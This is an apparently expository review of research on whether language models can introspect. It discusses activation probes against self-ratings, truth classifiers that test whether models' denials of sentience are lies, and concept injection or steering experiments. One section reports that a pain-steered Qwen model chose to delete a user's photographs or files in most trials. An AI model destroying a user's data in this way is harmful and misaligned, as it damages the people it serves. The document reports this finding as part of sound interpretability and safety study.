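An activation probe gives researchers a second measure of a model's internal state, which they can compare with the model's rating on the questionnaire. The probe is a direction in the model's activation space that converts the activations at any token into a single score, so researchers can measure the state before the model receives the question. A questionnaire can't do this.

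### Building an activation probe

Martorell and Bianchi built four probes for each of their models, running from sad to happy, bored to interested, distracted to focused, and planning to impulsive. To build the first, which they call wellbeing, they had the model answer 20 neutral questions, such as what photosynthesis is, once under a system prompt telling it to be happy and once under a prompt telling it to be sad. Both sets of answers covered the same subjects, so the difference between them should mostly reflect the prompts.

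They then averaged the activations over the tokens of the responses. For each activation *j* in a layer, write *h*⁺ⱼ and *h*⁻ⱼ for its means under the happy and sad prompts. The probe's direction **v** has entries proportional to

(*h*⁺ⱼ − *h*⁻ⱼ) / ½(Var⁺ⱼ + Var⁻ⱼ),

scaled so that **v** has length 1. The score of any set of activations **a** is **a** · **v**.

Suppose a layer has only two activations. They average 2 and 10 under the happy prompt and 1 and 6 under the sad one, with variances of 0.25 and 16. The second activation changes more between prompts, but it also varies far more from response to response. Dividing by the variances turns the differences of 1 and 4 into 4 and 0.25, so the direction is about (0.998, 0.062) and the score depends almost entirely on the first activation. This division matters for Google's Gemma 3 models, in which one activation accounts for a large share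 of the variance. Without it, the probes for these models failed or pointed the wrong way over whole ranges of layers.

Martorell and Bianchi scored 20 new texts for each end of the scale and chose the layer with the widest gap between the two sets. The gaps at the chosen layers were between 1.5 and 6.3 standard deviations. They acknowledge that these figures are somewhat inflated because they used the same texts to choose the layers.

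They ran two further checks. First, they steered each model in both directions along each probe and had another model judge which response sounded happier, more interested and so on. The judge picked the intended response between 63 and 97 per cent of the time. Second, they told the models mid-conversation to respond, for example, in the happiest way possible or in the opposite way, and read the probes on the new responses. The scores differed in the expected direction for every probe in every model, and all but one of the differences were significant.

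These checks show that the probes track a response's tone, but they can't show that the probes measure anything else, because the judge read only text and the training prompts specified a tone. The happy prompt called for happiness to show "mostly in phrasing and cadence", and the bored prompt called for minimal responses.

### Ratings and readings in a conversation

Martorell and Bianchi tested eight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. Most were about everyday matters, but 40 of the topics, such as another rejected job application, were meant to bring out a particular state. After each of the model's responses, the researchers asked it for a probability-weighted rating, from 0 to 9, of one of the four states. They removed the question and answer from the conversation before the next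 turn.

They compared the ratings with probe readings from three places. Each number below is the change in the rating, in standard deviations, for each standard deviation of the probe reading, averaged over the eight models after adjusting for trends over the conversation.

| Probe reading | Wellbeing | Interest | Focus | Impulsivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the question (average over the last response) | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
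| After the question (token where the answer begins) | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| After an ordinary message (token where the next response begins) | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Eight models and four concepts give 32 combinations. Before the question, the probe's reading had a positive and significant association with the rating in 13 combinations, and in those it explained 2.0 per cent of the variance in the rating. After the question, the association was positive and significant in 19 combinations, and in those the probe explained 13.6 per cent. Both figures are inflated because they cover only the significant cases. Over all 32 combinations, the probe explained 1.0 per cent before the question and 8.4 per cent after it.

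The reading after the question comes from a single token, whereas the reading before it covers a whole response. To check whether this mattered, Martorell and Bianchi also took a reading at the token where that earlier response began. The association was 0.14 for wellbeing and at most 0.04 for the other concepts, so using a single token doesn't explain the difference. The association with the reading before the question was still at most 0.11 when the model was asked how it had felt while writing its last response.

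Over the ten turns, ratings and probe readings often moved in opposite directions. The average wellbeing rating rose by 0.70 points while the probe reading fell by 0.63 standard deviations. Interest and focus followed the same pattern. Someone who relied on the ratings would have concluded that the models were growing happier and more interested.

An earlier version of the paper, *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, recommended self-reports as a way to track a model's states. In 40 conversations with Llama 3.2 3B, ratings correlated with readings taken before the question at between 0.40 and 0.76. In the later version, the associations for the same model are between 0.01 and 0.06, and none is significant. The earlier correlations pooled all the conversations, so a gloomy topic could lower both the rating and the reading. The later analysis uses changes within each conversation.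 But the researchers also changed the conversations and the formula for the probes, so we can't tell how much each change contributed to the drop.

### How far the question moves the reading

Asking a model about its feelings moved the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with sending it an ordinary message. On average, the readings shifted towards less happy, less interested, less focused and more impulsive. Asking about the length of the model's last response moved the readings about as far and in the same directions, so the mention of feelings can't be the cause.

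All the questions used one template, which instructed the model to reply with only a number. This resembles the bored prompt's instruction to give minimal responses, so it may explain part of the shift without any change in mood. The interest reading moved furthest, by an average of 5.3 standard deviations.

The question also hid most of the differences the readings would otherwise have shown. For the four concepts, readings at the start of consecutive responses correlated at 0.41 to 0.58 when an ordinary message came between them. Readings after the question correlated with those after the ordinary message at only 0.00 to 0.17. But some effect of the conversation must have survived, because ratings followed the reading after the question more closely in later turns than in the first.

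That reading comes from the token at which the model produces its rating. The activations there must already contain information about the coming digit, and a happiness probe might pick up whether that digit is a 7 or a 3. Martorell and Bianchi found that the wellbeing rating followed the reading after its own question (0.33) much better than the reading after the length question (0.07). They take this to mean that the rating depends on the state produced by its own question. But we would expect the same result if the probe partly detected the coming digit. Repeating the question with 0 as the happiest rating would help separate these explanations.

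### Steering before and after the question

Correlations can't show whether the state affects the rating, so the researchers steered the models along each probe's direction while they processed the conversation, the question and the start of the answer. Ratings moved significantly in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations and in the opposite direction in two. The average rating changed by 2.1 points for wellbeing, and by about 1 point for each of the others, between steering towards the low end and steering towards the high end. The text was the same each time, so it can't explain the change.

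As a control, Martorell and Bianchi also steered two of the Llama models along 20 random directions of the same size. In the 3B model, steering along the probe direction moved the rating more than any of the random directions did for every concept except wellbeing. In the 1B model, this was true only for wellbeing.

They also tried steering the 3B model only before the question or only from the question onwards. The table shows the change in the rating, in points.

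| Concept | Throughout | Only before the question | From the question onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.47 |
| Interest | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Focus | 2.75 | 0.81 | 1.86 |
| Impulsivity | 1.54 | 0.04 | 1.36 |

Steering the model before the question moved the probe reading on its last response by 9 to 16 times the reading's usual standard deviation, but only the focus rating changed much. This is evidence that the ratings depend little on the earlier state, and it is stronger than the evidence from the weak correlations, although it comes from one small model.

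### A state that the question produced

These results complicate the charge of circularity. Suppose the item "I feel restless when nothing is happening" activates a model's representation of its own restlessness, which raises the probability of a "4". The rating then depends on a real internal state. But if the item would have produced that state after any conversation, a researcher can't use the "4" to determine whether a long, tedious conversation had made the model restless. Inferring the model's earlier state from the rating is therefore still circular.

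If a response only echoes the item's wording, the word "restless" makes a "4" more likely without involving the model's representation of its own restlessness, so changing that representation would not change the rating. Steering that representation after the question can therefore distinguish an echo from a response that depends on the state, but it can't show that the state existed before the question.

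For claims about the earlier state, the condition for dependence on an internal state has to specify a time. Write *S*₀ for the relevant aspect of the state before the question. The researcher needs to show that

Pr(*R* | *P* = *p*, *S*₀ set to *s*₁) ≠ Pr(*R* | *P* = *p*, *S*₀ set to *s*₂).

In Llama 3.2 3B, steering before the question had a sizeable effect on the focus rating and almost none on the other three.

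A state produced by the question could still reveal a disposition, for example if one model reliably becomes restless when it reads the question and another doesn't. The researcher would then be studying how models react to the question rather than the state they were in before it.

### Which state the rating follows

A wellbeing rating should follow the wellbeing probe more closely than the other three. But ratings were most strongly associated with their own probe in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and randomly reassigning the probes to the concepts would give about 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, the focus rating had an association of 0.67 with the wellbeing probe, 0.43 with the interest probe and 0.03 with the focus probe. Martorell and Bianchi checked whether similarity between the probes caused this, but it explained at most 11 per cent of the variance in these associations.

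The ratings also tended to rise and fall together across concepts, with an average correlation of 0.23, compared with 0.02 for the probe readings after the question. This is possibly because a model forms a general impression of how well the conversation is going and uses it for every question. The models' ratings of their own focus even followed their ratings of the user's focus (0.38) more closely than their ratings of how focused "the assistant" seemed (0.31), although the other three concepts showed the opposite pattern.

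### Denials of sentience

Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*, used activation probes to check models' answers about whether they are conscious. They put 51 yes-or-no questions to models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Each question had versions about the model itself, language models in general, and humans (for example, whether humans have subjective experiences).

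Their probes were truth classifiers, which estimate from the activations whether the model treats "yes" as the true answer. They trained the classifiers on questions with known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises. To keep the classifiers from learning to predict what the model is about to write, they also included training examples in which the system prompt told the model to always answer "yes" or always answer "no". The table gives the average probability of "yes" for three of the models.

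| Model | Answer about humans | Answer about itself | Classifier's estimate for the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

On another 82 questions about emotions, both the models' answers about themselves and the classifier's estimates averaged at most 0.03. When Kaiser and Enderby told Qwen always to answer "yes", its probability of answering "yes" rose to nearly 1, but the classifier's estimate that Qwen considered itself conscious stayed below 0.35.

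Two other types of classifier gave less clear results. Under the same order, the estimate from one rose from about 0.15 to 0.77. Both also disagreed with Qwen's answers when the questions contained a negation, such as whether it is true that Qwen is not conscious. Kaiser and Enderby discount these classifiers because they were less accurate on questions with known answers. This is reasonable, but it means their conclusion depends mostly on one type of classifier.

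When asked about senses other than sight, GPT-OSS gave "yes" an average probability of 0.71, and the truth classifier's estimate was also 0.71. But in its written reasoning before answering, the model sometimes took "you" to mean people in general. The classifier can therefore indicate that a model believes its answer to the question as the model understood it, but not that the answer is true of the model.

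Kaiser and Enderby used a classifier to read the activations at the last token of each question. This could reveal a model that represented one answer as true while giving another, but they found no clear sign of that. However, a model that has learned in training to deny being conscious may represent the denial as true as soon as it reads the question. The classifier and the answer would then agree because both reflect the same training. Reading the activations before the question wouldn't solve this problem, since the model has no reason to represent an answer yet. An earlier reading would be more useful for detecting a passing state such as distress, which a probe could look for before anyone mentions feelings.

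Kaiser and Enderby treat their results as evidence against sentience in these models. The results are better evidence that the models aren't lying, and the researchers grant that a truthful model may still lack accurate knowledge of itself.

### What a probe can miss

It seems unlikely that the associations before the question are weak only because the probes missed the relevant state. The probes were trained on averages over whole responses, so they should work at least as well on the model's last response as on the single token after the question. Steering before the question also had little effect. But both tests use the same direction, so neither would detect a kind of happiness that the model represents elsewhere in its activations.

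A good probe can also find information that the model hardly uses. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on eight emotion scores from the activations of two small Qwen models. The classifiers distinguished positive from negative tweets with 89 and 91 per cent accuracy. But removing the emotion directions from the activations lowered the models' own accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing random directions that changed the activations by a similar amount. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, probes applied just before the models' reports could tell an injected pain state from sadness at least 98 per cent of the time, although the models did not report the pain state.

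Researchers can check whether a probe has learned only surface wording by testing it on texts whose wording points to the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this with probes that identify which capabilities a request calls for. On 220 misleading requests, the probes classified the tested property correctly 79 per cent of the time, compared with about 62 per cent for classifiers that used only the text. A similar test for a happiness probe could use good news in flat prose and bad news in a bright, encouraging tone.

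Results from small open models may also not hold for the largest ones. Within the Llama and Gemma families, the question changed the readings less in larger models, but the average association between ratings and the state before the question did not grow significantly with size. The largest of these models had only 27 billion parameters.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 includes a similar comparison. In interviews about its own circumstances, the model rated its sentiment from 1 to 7, and Anthropic read probes for 57 emotion concepts on the turn when it gave the rating. The strongest correlations with the rating were 0.40 for "refreshed" and −0.37 for "exasperated". The first corresponds to about 16 per cent of the variance, close to the 13.6 per cent that Martorell and Bianchi found after the question, although choosing the strongest of 57 probes inflates the figure.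 Here too, wording affected the readings, which became more positive when Anthropic introduced a question as part of an interview by its model welfare team. Anthropic warns that the probes also respond to surface meaning and context. Because the readings come from the same turn as the rating, they can't show whether the rating reflected a state the model was in before the question.

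## Changing the internal state while the prompt stays fixed

Suppose a researcher gives a model the item "I feel restless when nothing is happening" many times, and adds a restlessness direction to the model's activations in half of the runs. If the average rating is 2 without the direction and 4 with it, the intervention must have caused the difference, because the prompt, including any leading wording, was identical in every run. This method, called steering or injection, answers the circularity objection more directly than any other design.

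A changed report can still have an uninteresting cause. The added direction might make "yes" more likely after any question. It might make words about restlessness more likely in anything the model writes. Or it might disrupt the model so much that all its answers become unusual. Much of the research on injection consists of controls for these effects.

### Concept injection

Lindsey developed the best-known version, concept injection, on Anthropic's Claude models. A trial runs as follows.

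1. To find a direction for a word such as "bread", the researcher asks the model to talk about bread, records its activations just before it answers, and subtracts its average activations for other words.
2. A new prompt explains that researchers can inject "thoughts" into the model and do so only on some trials. It asks whether the model detects one and, if so, what it is about.
3. While the model processes this question and writes its response, a program adds the direction, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the activations at one layer.
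4. A second model grades the response. It counts as a success only if it is coherent, reports an injected thought, names the right concept, and reports the detection before mentioning the concept.

The rule about order matters because a steered model can discover the injection from its own output. In one trial with "amphitheaters", the model started to deny detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-denial, remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer.

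Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best strength and the best layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. When nothing was injected, the publicly released models made no false claims in 100 trials. That result is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent, still well below 20 per cent, so the gap is real. However, choosing the best layer and strength somewhat inflates the 20 per cent figure.

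Most questionnaire items don't mention that anyone might have tampered with the respondent. Lindsey removed the explanation of possible tampering and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual. Injecting a concept then raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only 2 of 50 responses suggested awareness of the concept.

Another of Lindsey's experiments tested a state that existed before the question. Lindsey forced an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's response and then asked whether the model had meant to write it. Opus 4.1 usually answered no. When Lindsey also injected the "bread" direction into the activations that preceded the word, the model sometimes answered yes. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the model's answer must have depended on the earlier activations.

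### A general push towards "yes"

Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. A smaller model failed a similar check. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), Hahami, Sinha and colleagues injected concepts into Llama 3.1 8B while it processed a sentence, then asked whether it had detected an injected thought there. After they adjusted for the model's usual preference for "no", detection accuracy reached 97.3 per cent with strong injections at the first layer.

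But those injections raised the log odds of "yes" over "no" by 3.19 on this question and by almost the same amount, 3.22, on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999. Without an injection, the log odds of claiming a detection were −3.96, so a rise of 3.19 raises the probability of "yes" from 2 to 32 per cent, and the model would still usually answer "no".

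Hahami and colleagues then asked questions that a push towards "yes" wouldn't help Llama answer. They injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which one. Llama was right up to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. When they injected concepts into two sentences at different strengths, it identified the sentence with the stronger injection up to 83 per cent of the time. Llama lost both abilities when the injection came after about layer 10 of 32. Three of the same researchers acknowledge in a follow-up, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), that the push towards "yes" may not occur in much larger models.

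Locating an injection may require very little self-knowledge. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the activations of OLMo 3 32B to identify which of nine sentences had received the injection. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. In the released base model, the classifier scored 99.1 per cent and the model 89.6 per cent. Even when the network's weights were random, the classifier scored 37 per cent, against 11 per cent for guessing. The architecture therefore carries forward a trace of the injection even without training, and a model could learn to report where that trace is without being able to report anything else about its processing.

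### Asking after the injection has stopped

If the steering direction is still active while the model answers, it can act on the answer directly. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, avoided this by steering Qwen2.5-Coder 32B only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, whose text they had fixed in advance. They stopped steering before asking the model whether anyone had injected a concept, so only the stored results of processing the earlier tokens could carry a trace of the injection. This design tests whether the answer depends on the model's state before the question. That dependence was mostly absent when Martorell and Bianchi steered a small Llama model.

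When asked with no further information, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.2 per cent without an injection and 0.3 per cent with one. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states, the probability rose to 0.8 per cent without an injection and 39.9 per cent with one. They also tried unrelated questions.

| Question | Largest shift towards "yes" (percentage points) |
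|---|---|
| Whether someone injected a concept | 39.1 |
| Fixed answer, such as whether humans can breathe underwater | Under 0.2 |
| No right answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza | 8.0 |
| Confusing, such as whether snakes have eyelids | 25.8 |

The fixed-answer questions are a weaker control than the questions with no right answer, because the injection could raise the odds of "yes" equally on every question and barely change the fixed answers. Going from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 80. If a factual question starts with a 0.001 per cent probability of "yes", the same multiplication raises it to only 0.08 per cent. A question with no right answer that started at 50 per cent would rise to 99 per cent. The observed shift of at most 8 points on these questions is good evidence that the injection does not raise the odds equally on every question.

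Under several of the prompts, answers to the confusing questions shifted more than answers to the question about injection. Part of the effect may therefore come from the injection making the model less certain, which would matter most on questions it already answered unreliably. Random noise of the same size as the concept directions had almost no effect, so if this explanation is right, random disruption of that size isn't enough to cause the uncertainty.

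The result also depended heavily on wording. Across 24 combinations of question and background document, accuracy ranged from 50 to 84 per cent, where 50 is chance. The best combination was a passage of meaningless filler followed by a vague question about whether some concept seemed salient. In Llama 3.3 70B, the helpful document lowered accuracy from 75 to 38 per cent. Because steered and unsteered runs use the same prompt, wording can't explain a difference between their answers, but it can determine whether the answers differ at all.

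### Naming the concept

Injecting the direction for "bread" makes a model more likely to say "bread", so it may name the concept correctly without recognizing anything about its state. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* uses the term "causal bypassing" for this kind of problem, in which the intervention produces an accurate-looking report without acting through the state being reported. A report that something was injected is better evidence of recognition, because the direction for "bread" has no obvious connection with the idea of an injection.

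*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) separated the two abilities in Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts.

| | Qwen3 235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an injection, by layer | 3.6–53.9% | 4.3–31.7% |
| Named the right concept, by layer | 1.3–13.9% | 0.7–12.9% |
| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

These rates leave out garbled and off-topic responses. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it was "apple" 75 per cent of the time. Wrong guesses in both models tended to be common, concrete, pleasant things, regardless of the injected concept. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, we would expect wrong guesses to resemble it, such as "cake" for "bread".

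Other results also suggest that detecting an injection and naming the concept are separate. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped steering Qwen at the end of the prompt, it reported injections about as often as before, but mentioned the right concept much less often at the later layers. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into a response, while correct ones took between 15 and 43 words on average, depending on the layer. We would expect this if continued steering gradually makes the right word more likely to appear in the text.

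Lederman and Mahowald used stricter controls than a few unrelated factual questions. They kept the story about injected thoughts but asked whether *another* model had received one. At many layers Qwen said "yes" about the other model as often as about itself, so they concentrated on layers where it did so less often. Even at those layers, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29 per cent of responses at one setting, and in 16 per cent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It still reported an injection in itself more often than it said "yes" to any of these control questions.

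Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found more evidence that a model's answers reflect which concept was injected. When Qwen chose from a numbered list of nine concepts, the mutual information between the injected concept and the choice reached 1.66 bits out of a possible 3.17. Qwen chose correctly 99.9 per cent of the time when the concept was "programming", but never when it was "cats" or "bread". These figures come from a layer shortly before the output and from the best of the 24 prompts. Lederman and Mahowald object that a trace of the concept can survive in the stored activations and raise the probability of the matching option without the model recognizing the concept as injected. The objection seems right, but it would apply to almost any question that offers the concept as an option.

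### Detecting an anomaly

A model that detects an injection but can't identify the injected concept could just be responding to anything unusual. Singh and colleagues tested this by adding trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but nothing was injected into its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both detected real injections, often classified these trials as injections too. When given a third option for manipulation through the text, neither model could reliably distinguish such manipulation from an injection.

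*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* argues that detecting an internally caused change counts as introspective access, provided that the report depends on the change internally and does not merely translate it into an answer. This definition is reasonable but too weak for a questionnaire probe. A model that can detect only that its state is odd can't meaningfully rate restlessness as distinct from anxiety.

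Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of how a model detects injected concepts. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, they injected 500 concepts into Gemma 3 27B and traced the effect through its features, which are patterns of activity that an interpretability tool extracts from the network. "Gate" features in the later layers promote a default answer of "no". Hundreds of thousands of "evidence carrier" features, most of them soon after the injection layer, respond to disturbances in various directions and suppress the gates. When they suppress the gates enough, the model reports an injection.

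To test this account, Macar and colleagues set the strongest gates in steered runs back to their unsteered values. Detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they began the model's answer for it, the rate at which it named the concept fell only from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent. Copying the gates' steered values into unsteered runs produced false detections up to 25 per cent of the time.

They also found evidence that steering does not simply push the model towards "yes". If a single direction controlled the answer, steering along it would promote "yes" and steering the opposite way would promote "no". They took pairs of concepts that the model detected well and steered along the difference between the two, in both directions. Both directions triggered a report in 23 per cent of pairs.

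The default "no" seems to come from training. The base version of Gemma claimed an injection about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo, false alarms fell to nearly zero only after preference training, in which a model learns to favour one of two responses over the other. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 per cent. A model may therefore detect an injection and still answer "no" because of its training, though it might not have been able to say what it detected.

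### Injected pain

A word like "bread" is a poor substitute for the states that questionnaires ask about. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (November 2026), Emilio Ferrara asked whether models could report an added "pain" direction, which Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found in open models. In the earlier experiments, adding this direction led models to choose harmful actions, such as deleting a user's photographs.

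The main experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, and a version of that Qwen model with an adapter (a small set of extra weights) that removes its trained denial of feelings. Ferrara later repeated it on Qwen2.5 32B with and without such an adapter. Each model did 120 neutral tasks while a program added the pain direction, a sadness or fear direction, or a random one. In a new turn, the model had to say whether anything had changed and choose among pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push and nothing. The experiment used three wordings of the question and four steering strengths.

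Ferrara used three controls.

| Control | What it allows for |
|---|---|
| Sham run, with nothing added | A habit of claiming a change |
| Random directions that disrupt the output as much as the pain direction | Noticing disruption of any kind |
| Text-only control, with the steered answer in the transcript but no steering | Inferring the state from the model's own words |

Ferrara rescaled each random direction until it changed the model's next-token probabilities as much as the pain direction did, to within 3 per cent. This was necessary because two directions of the same length can disrupt a model by different amounts. If the pain direction disrupted the model more, the model could distinguish that direction from a random one without access to what the state represented.

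In 35 of the 36 combinations of model, wording and strength, the 7B and 8B models never named the injected pain. In the other, Llama named it in 4 of 120 trials, but also in 3 of the same 120 in the text-only control. Qwen 32B named it in none of 2,880 trials, with or without its adapter. Removing the denial of feelings did not help either. Under one wording, it made the 7B model choose a non-emotional pattern at least 90 per cent of the time, even in sham runs.

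Steering with the pain direction had stopped by the time these models answered, although the direction was still present in their processing of the earlier text. Ferrara therefore repeated the test with steering active through the question and the report. At about the strength used in the original pain research, the models named pain in at most 1.9 per cent of reports. At a higher strength, Llama named it in 37.8 per cent. However, the direction seems to have affected everything Llama wrote about emotion, because with the same steering it also named pain in 38.3 per cent of its judgements of the tone of a neutral passage by someone else.

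The text-only control measures a model's self-reports after it sees its steered words, and these reports reveal less than a reader could learn from the words themselves. When Ferrara presented strongly steered answers to an unsteered model as someone else's writing, the model identified pain in 15 to 79 per cent of them, depending on the configuration. Pain was often detectable in the models' answers even though they did not report it in themselves.

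The activations still carried the information when the reports failed. Just before the report, an activation probe could tell pain from sadness at least 98 per cent of the time, while the same method applied to the text-only transcripts was right only 58 to 77 per cent of the time. Ferrara also trained new adapters to report the injected condition, using transcripts whose wording was the same in every condition so that only the activations could give the answer. The adapters were right on all 40 held-out tasks in the 7B and 8B models, and one trained for the unmodified 32B model was also right on every task under the wording used in training.

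This shows that the models could learn to report the state, but not that they already had an unused ability to do so. Ferrara trained adapters on six directions and tested them on five new ones. The adapters named the new states correctly at most 6 per cent of the time when the question was worded as in training. The Qwen adapter called sadness "pain" every time. The adapters seem to have learned labels for particular directions, and they often gave a new state the label of a similar one.

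"Pain" may not be the right name for this state. When Llama completed sentences ending in "I feel:", the pain direction produced words such as "guilty" and "ashamed", but none of the 160 completions contained a word for physical pain. A model might reasonably have rejected "pain" as a description, but it could still have chosen sadness or reported some other change. Instead, it usually reported that nothing had changed.

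Changing the state also affected behaviour. Ferrara offered Qwen 32B a choice between deleting the user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp. It deleted the photographs in 80 per cent of trials under the pain direction, 29 per cent under sadness and none in sham runs. In a related task, it never named pain in its 1,212 reports, including 373 that followed a harmful choice. Some of this behaviour was a preference for the button described first. In the related task, the steered model deleted the user's files in 67 per cent of trials when the prompt described that button first and 9 per cent when it described it second.

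### Directions that change ratings or risk-taking

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, October 2026) used steering to test whether questionnaire answers and behaviour depend on the same internal state in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models played a card game and a balloon game, in both of which going further earns more but risks a loss. Separately, they answered the Big Five Inventory, scored for a risk-taking profile, and DOSPERT, a questionnaire about willingness to take risks.

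The researchers built directions from four kinds of material and compared each with random directions. The table gives the median effect, measured in standard deviations of the random directions' effects. They counted an effect as real only if it was above about 3.5 standard deviations.

| Source of the direction | Behaviour | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-taking people | 0.7 | 6.6 |
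| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| The model's own choices in the games | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 6.2 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |

The directions built from descriptions and personality profiles changed what the models reported but not how they played, while those built from the models' choices changed how they played but not what they reported. Only instructions affected both, and their effect on behaviour fell to 32 per cent of its original size once the researchers removed superficial cues, such as a preference for larger quantities.

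Kocielnik and colleagues added a direction that changed self-report to one that changed behaviour, and could raise reported and actual risk-taking together. When they reversed one of the two directions, reported and actual risk-taking moved in opposite directions for 69 to 89 per cent of such combinations. A questionnaire score can therefore depend on an internal state while the prompt stays fixed, and still be a wrong guide to how the model will behave.

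The direction itself can also introduce circularity. One personality profile contained words such as "outgoing" and "energetic", and the Big Five Inventory asks about the same traits. A direction built from these words may carry the questionnaire's subject into the activations, much as a leading prompt would. Kocielnik and colleagues raise this possibility and note that the two texts could share internal features without sharing words. The directions built from the models' choices have a different weakness. They kept only 7 per cent of their effect when the researchers tried them on the other game, so they probably capture a way of playing one game more than a general taste for risk.

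### Models, states and questions

Model size alone doesn't explain why some models seem able to introspect and others don't. Lindsey's best results came from the most capable Claude models, and the clearest negative results come from models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. But Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got a positive result from a 32B Qwen model, while Ferrara got a negative one from another 32B model of the same generation. The two results agree when the question is plain. Without the document, the first model gave "yes" a probability of only 0.3 per cent after an injection, and the second, without its adapter, always denied any change. Size can't explain the 39.9 per cent, which appeared only when the prompt changed. Outsiders also can't check Lindsey's results on the same models, because Anthropic doesn't release their weights.

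Results also depend on which state is injected. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". In Ferrara's experiments, injecting joy, calm or topics such as the ocean often raised the probability of the matching answer in Qwen but seldom changed the answer. With steering active during the report, Qwen 7B named strongly injected fear in 37 per cent of reports about itself, compared with 8 per cent when judging someone else's passage. Injecting pain had almost no such effect. A single positive result for "bread" or even "fear" is therefore weak evidence that a model's ratings of its own distress can be trusted.

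Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of injection layer. Hahami and colleagues found that Llama 8B could locate only early injections, and Ferrara's main experiments injected at layer 16 of the same model. When Ferrara moved the injection to layer 8 and forced a choice between two states, Llama's answers shifted towards sadness, joy and the ocean, but still not towards pain.

Models are best at locating an injection, worse at telling whether there was one, and worst at identifying what was injected. Rating how strongly a particular state is present, as a questionnaire requires, is harder still. The nearest test of this is Hahami and colleagues' comparison of two injections, in which the model only had to say which was stronger.

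Finally, steering puts a model into states that it may never reach by itself. As an earlier section described, almost surely no prompt could produce the activations of a steered model. The added vectors are also large. Rubin and colleagues' main test used one four times as long as a typical activation vector, and the strongest in Ferrara's main experiment was one and a half times as long. Lindsey warns that it is unclear how results from such an unnatural setting apply to ordinary use. This problem affects both positive and negative findings. An injected state may be easier to detect than a natural one because it clashes with everything else in the conversation, and harder to describe because the model never learned to put such a state into words.
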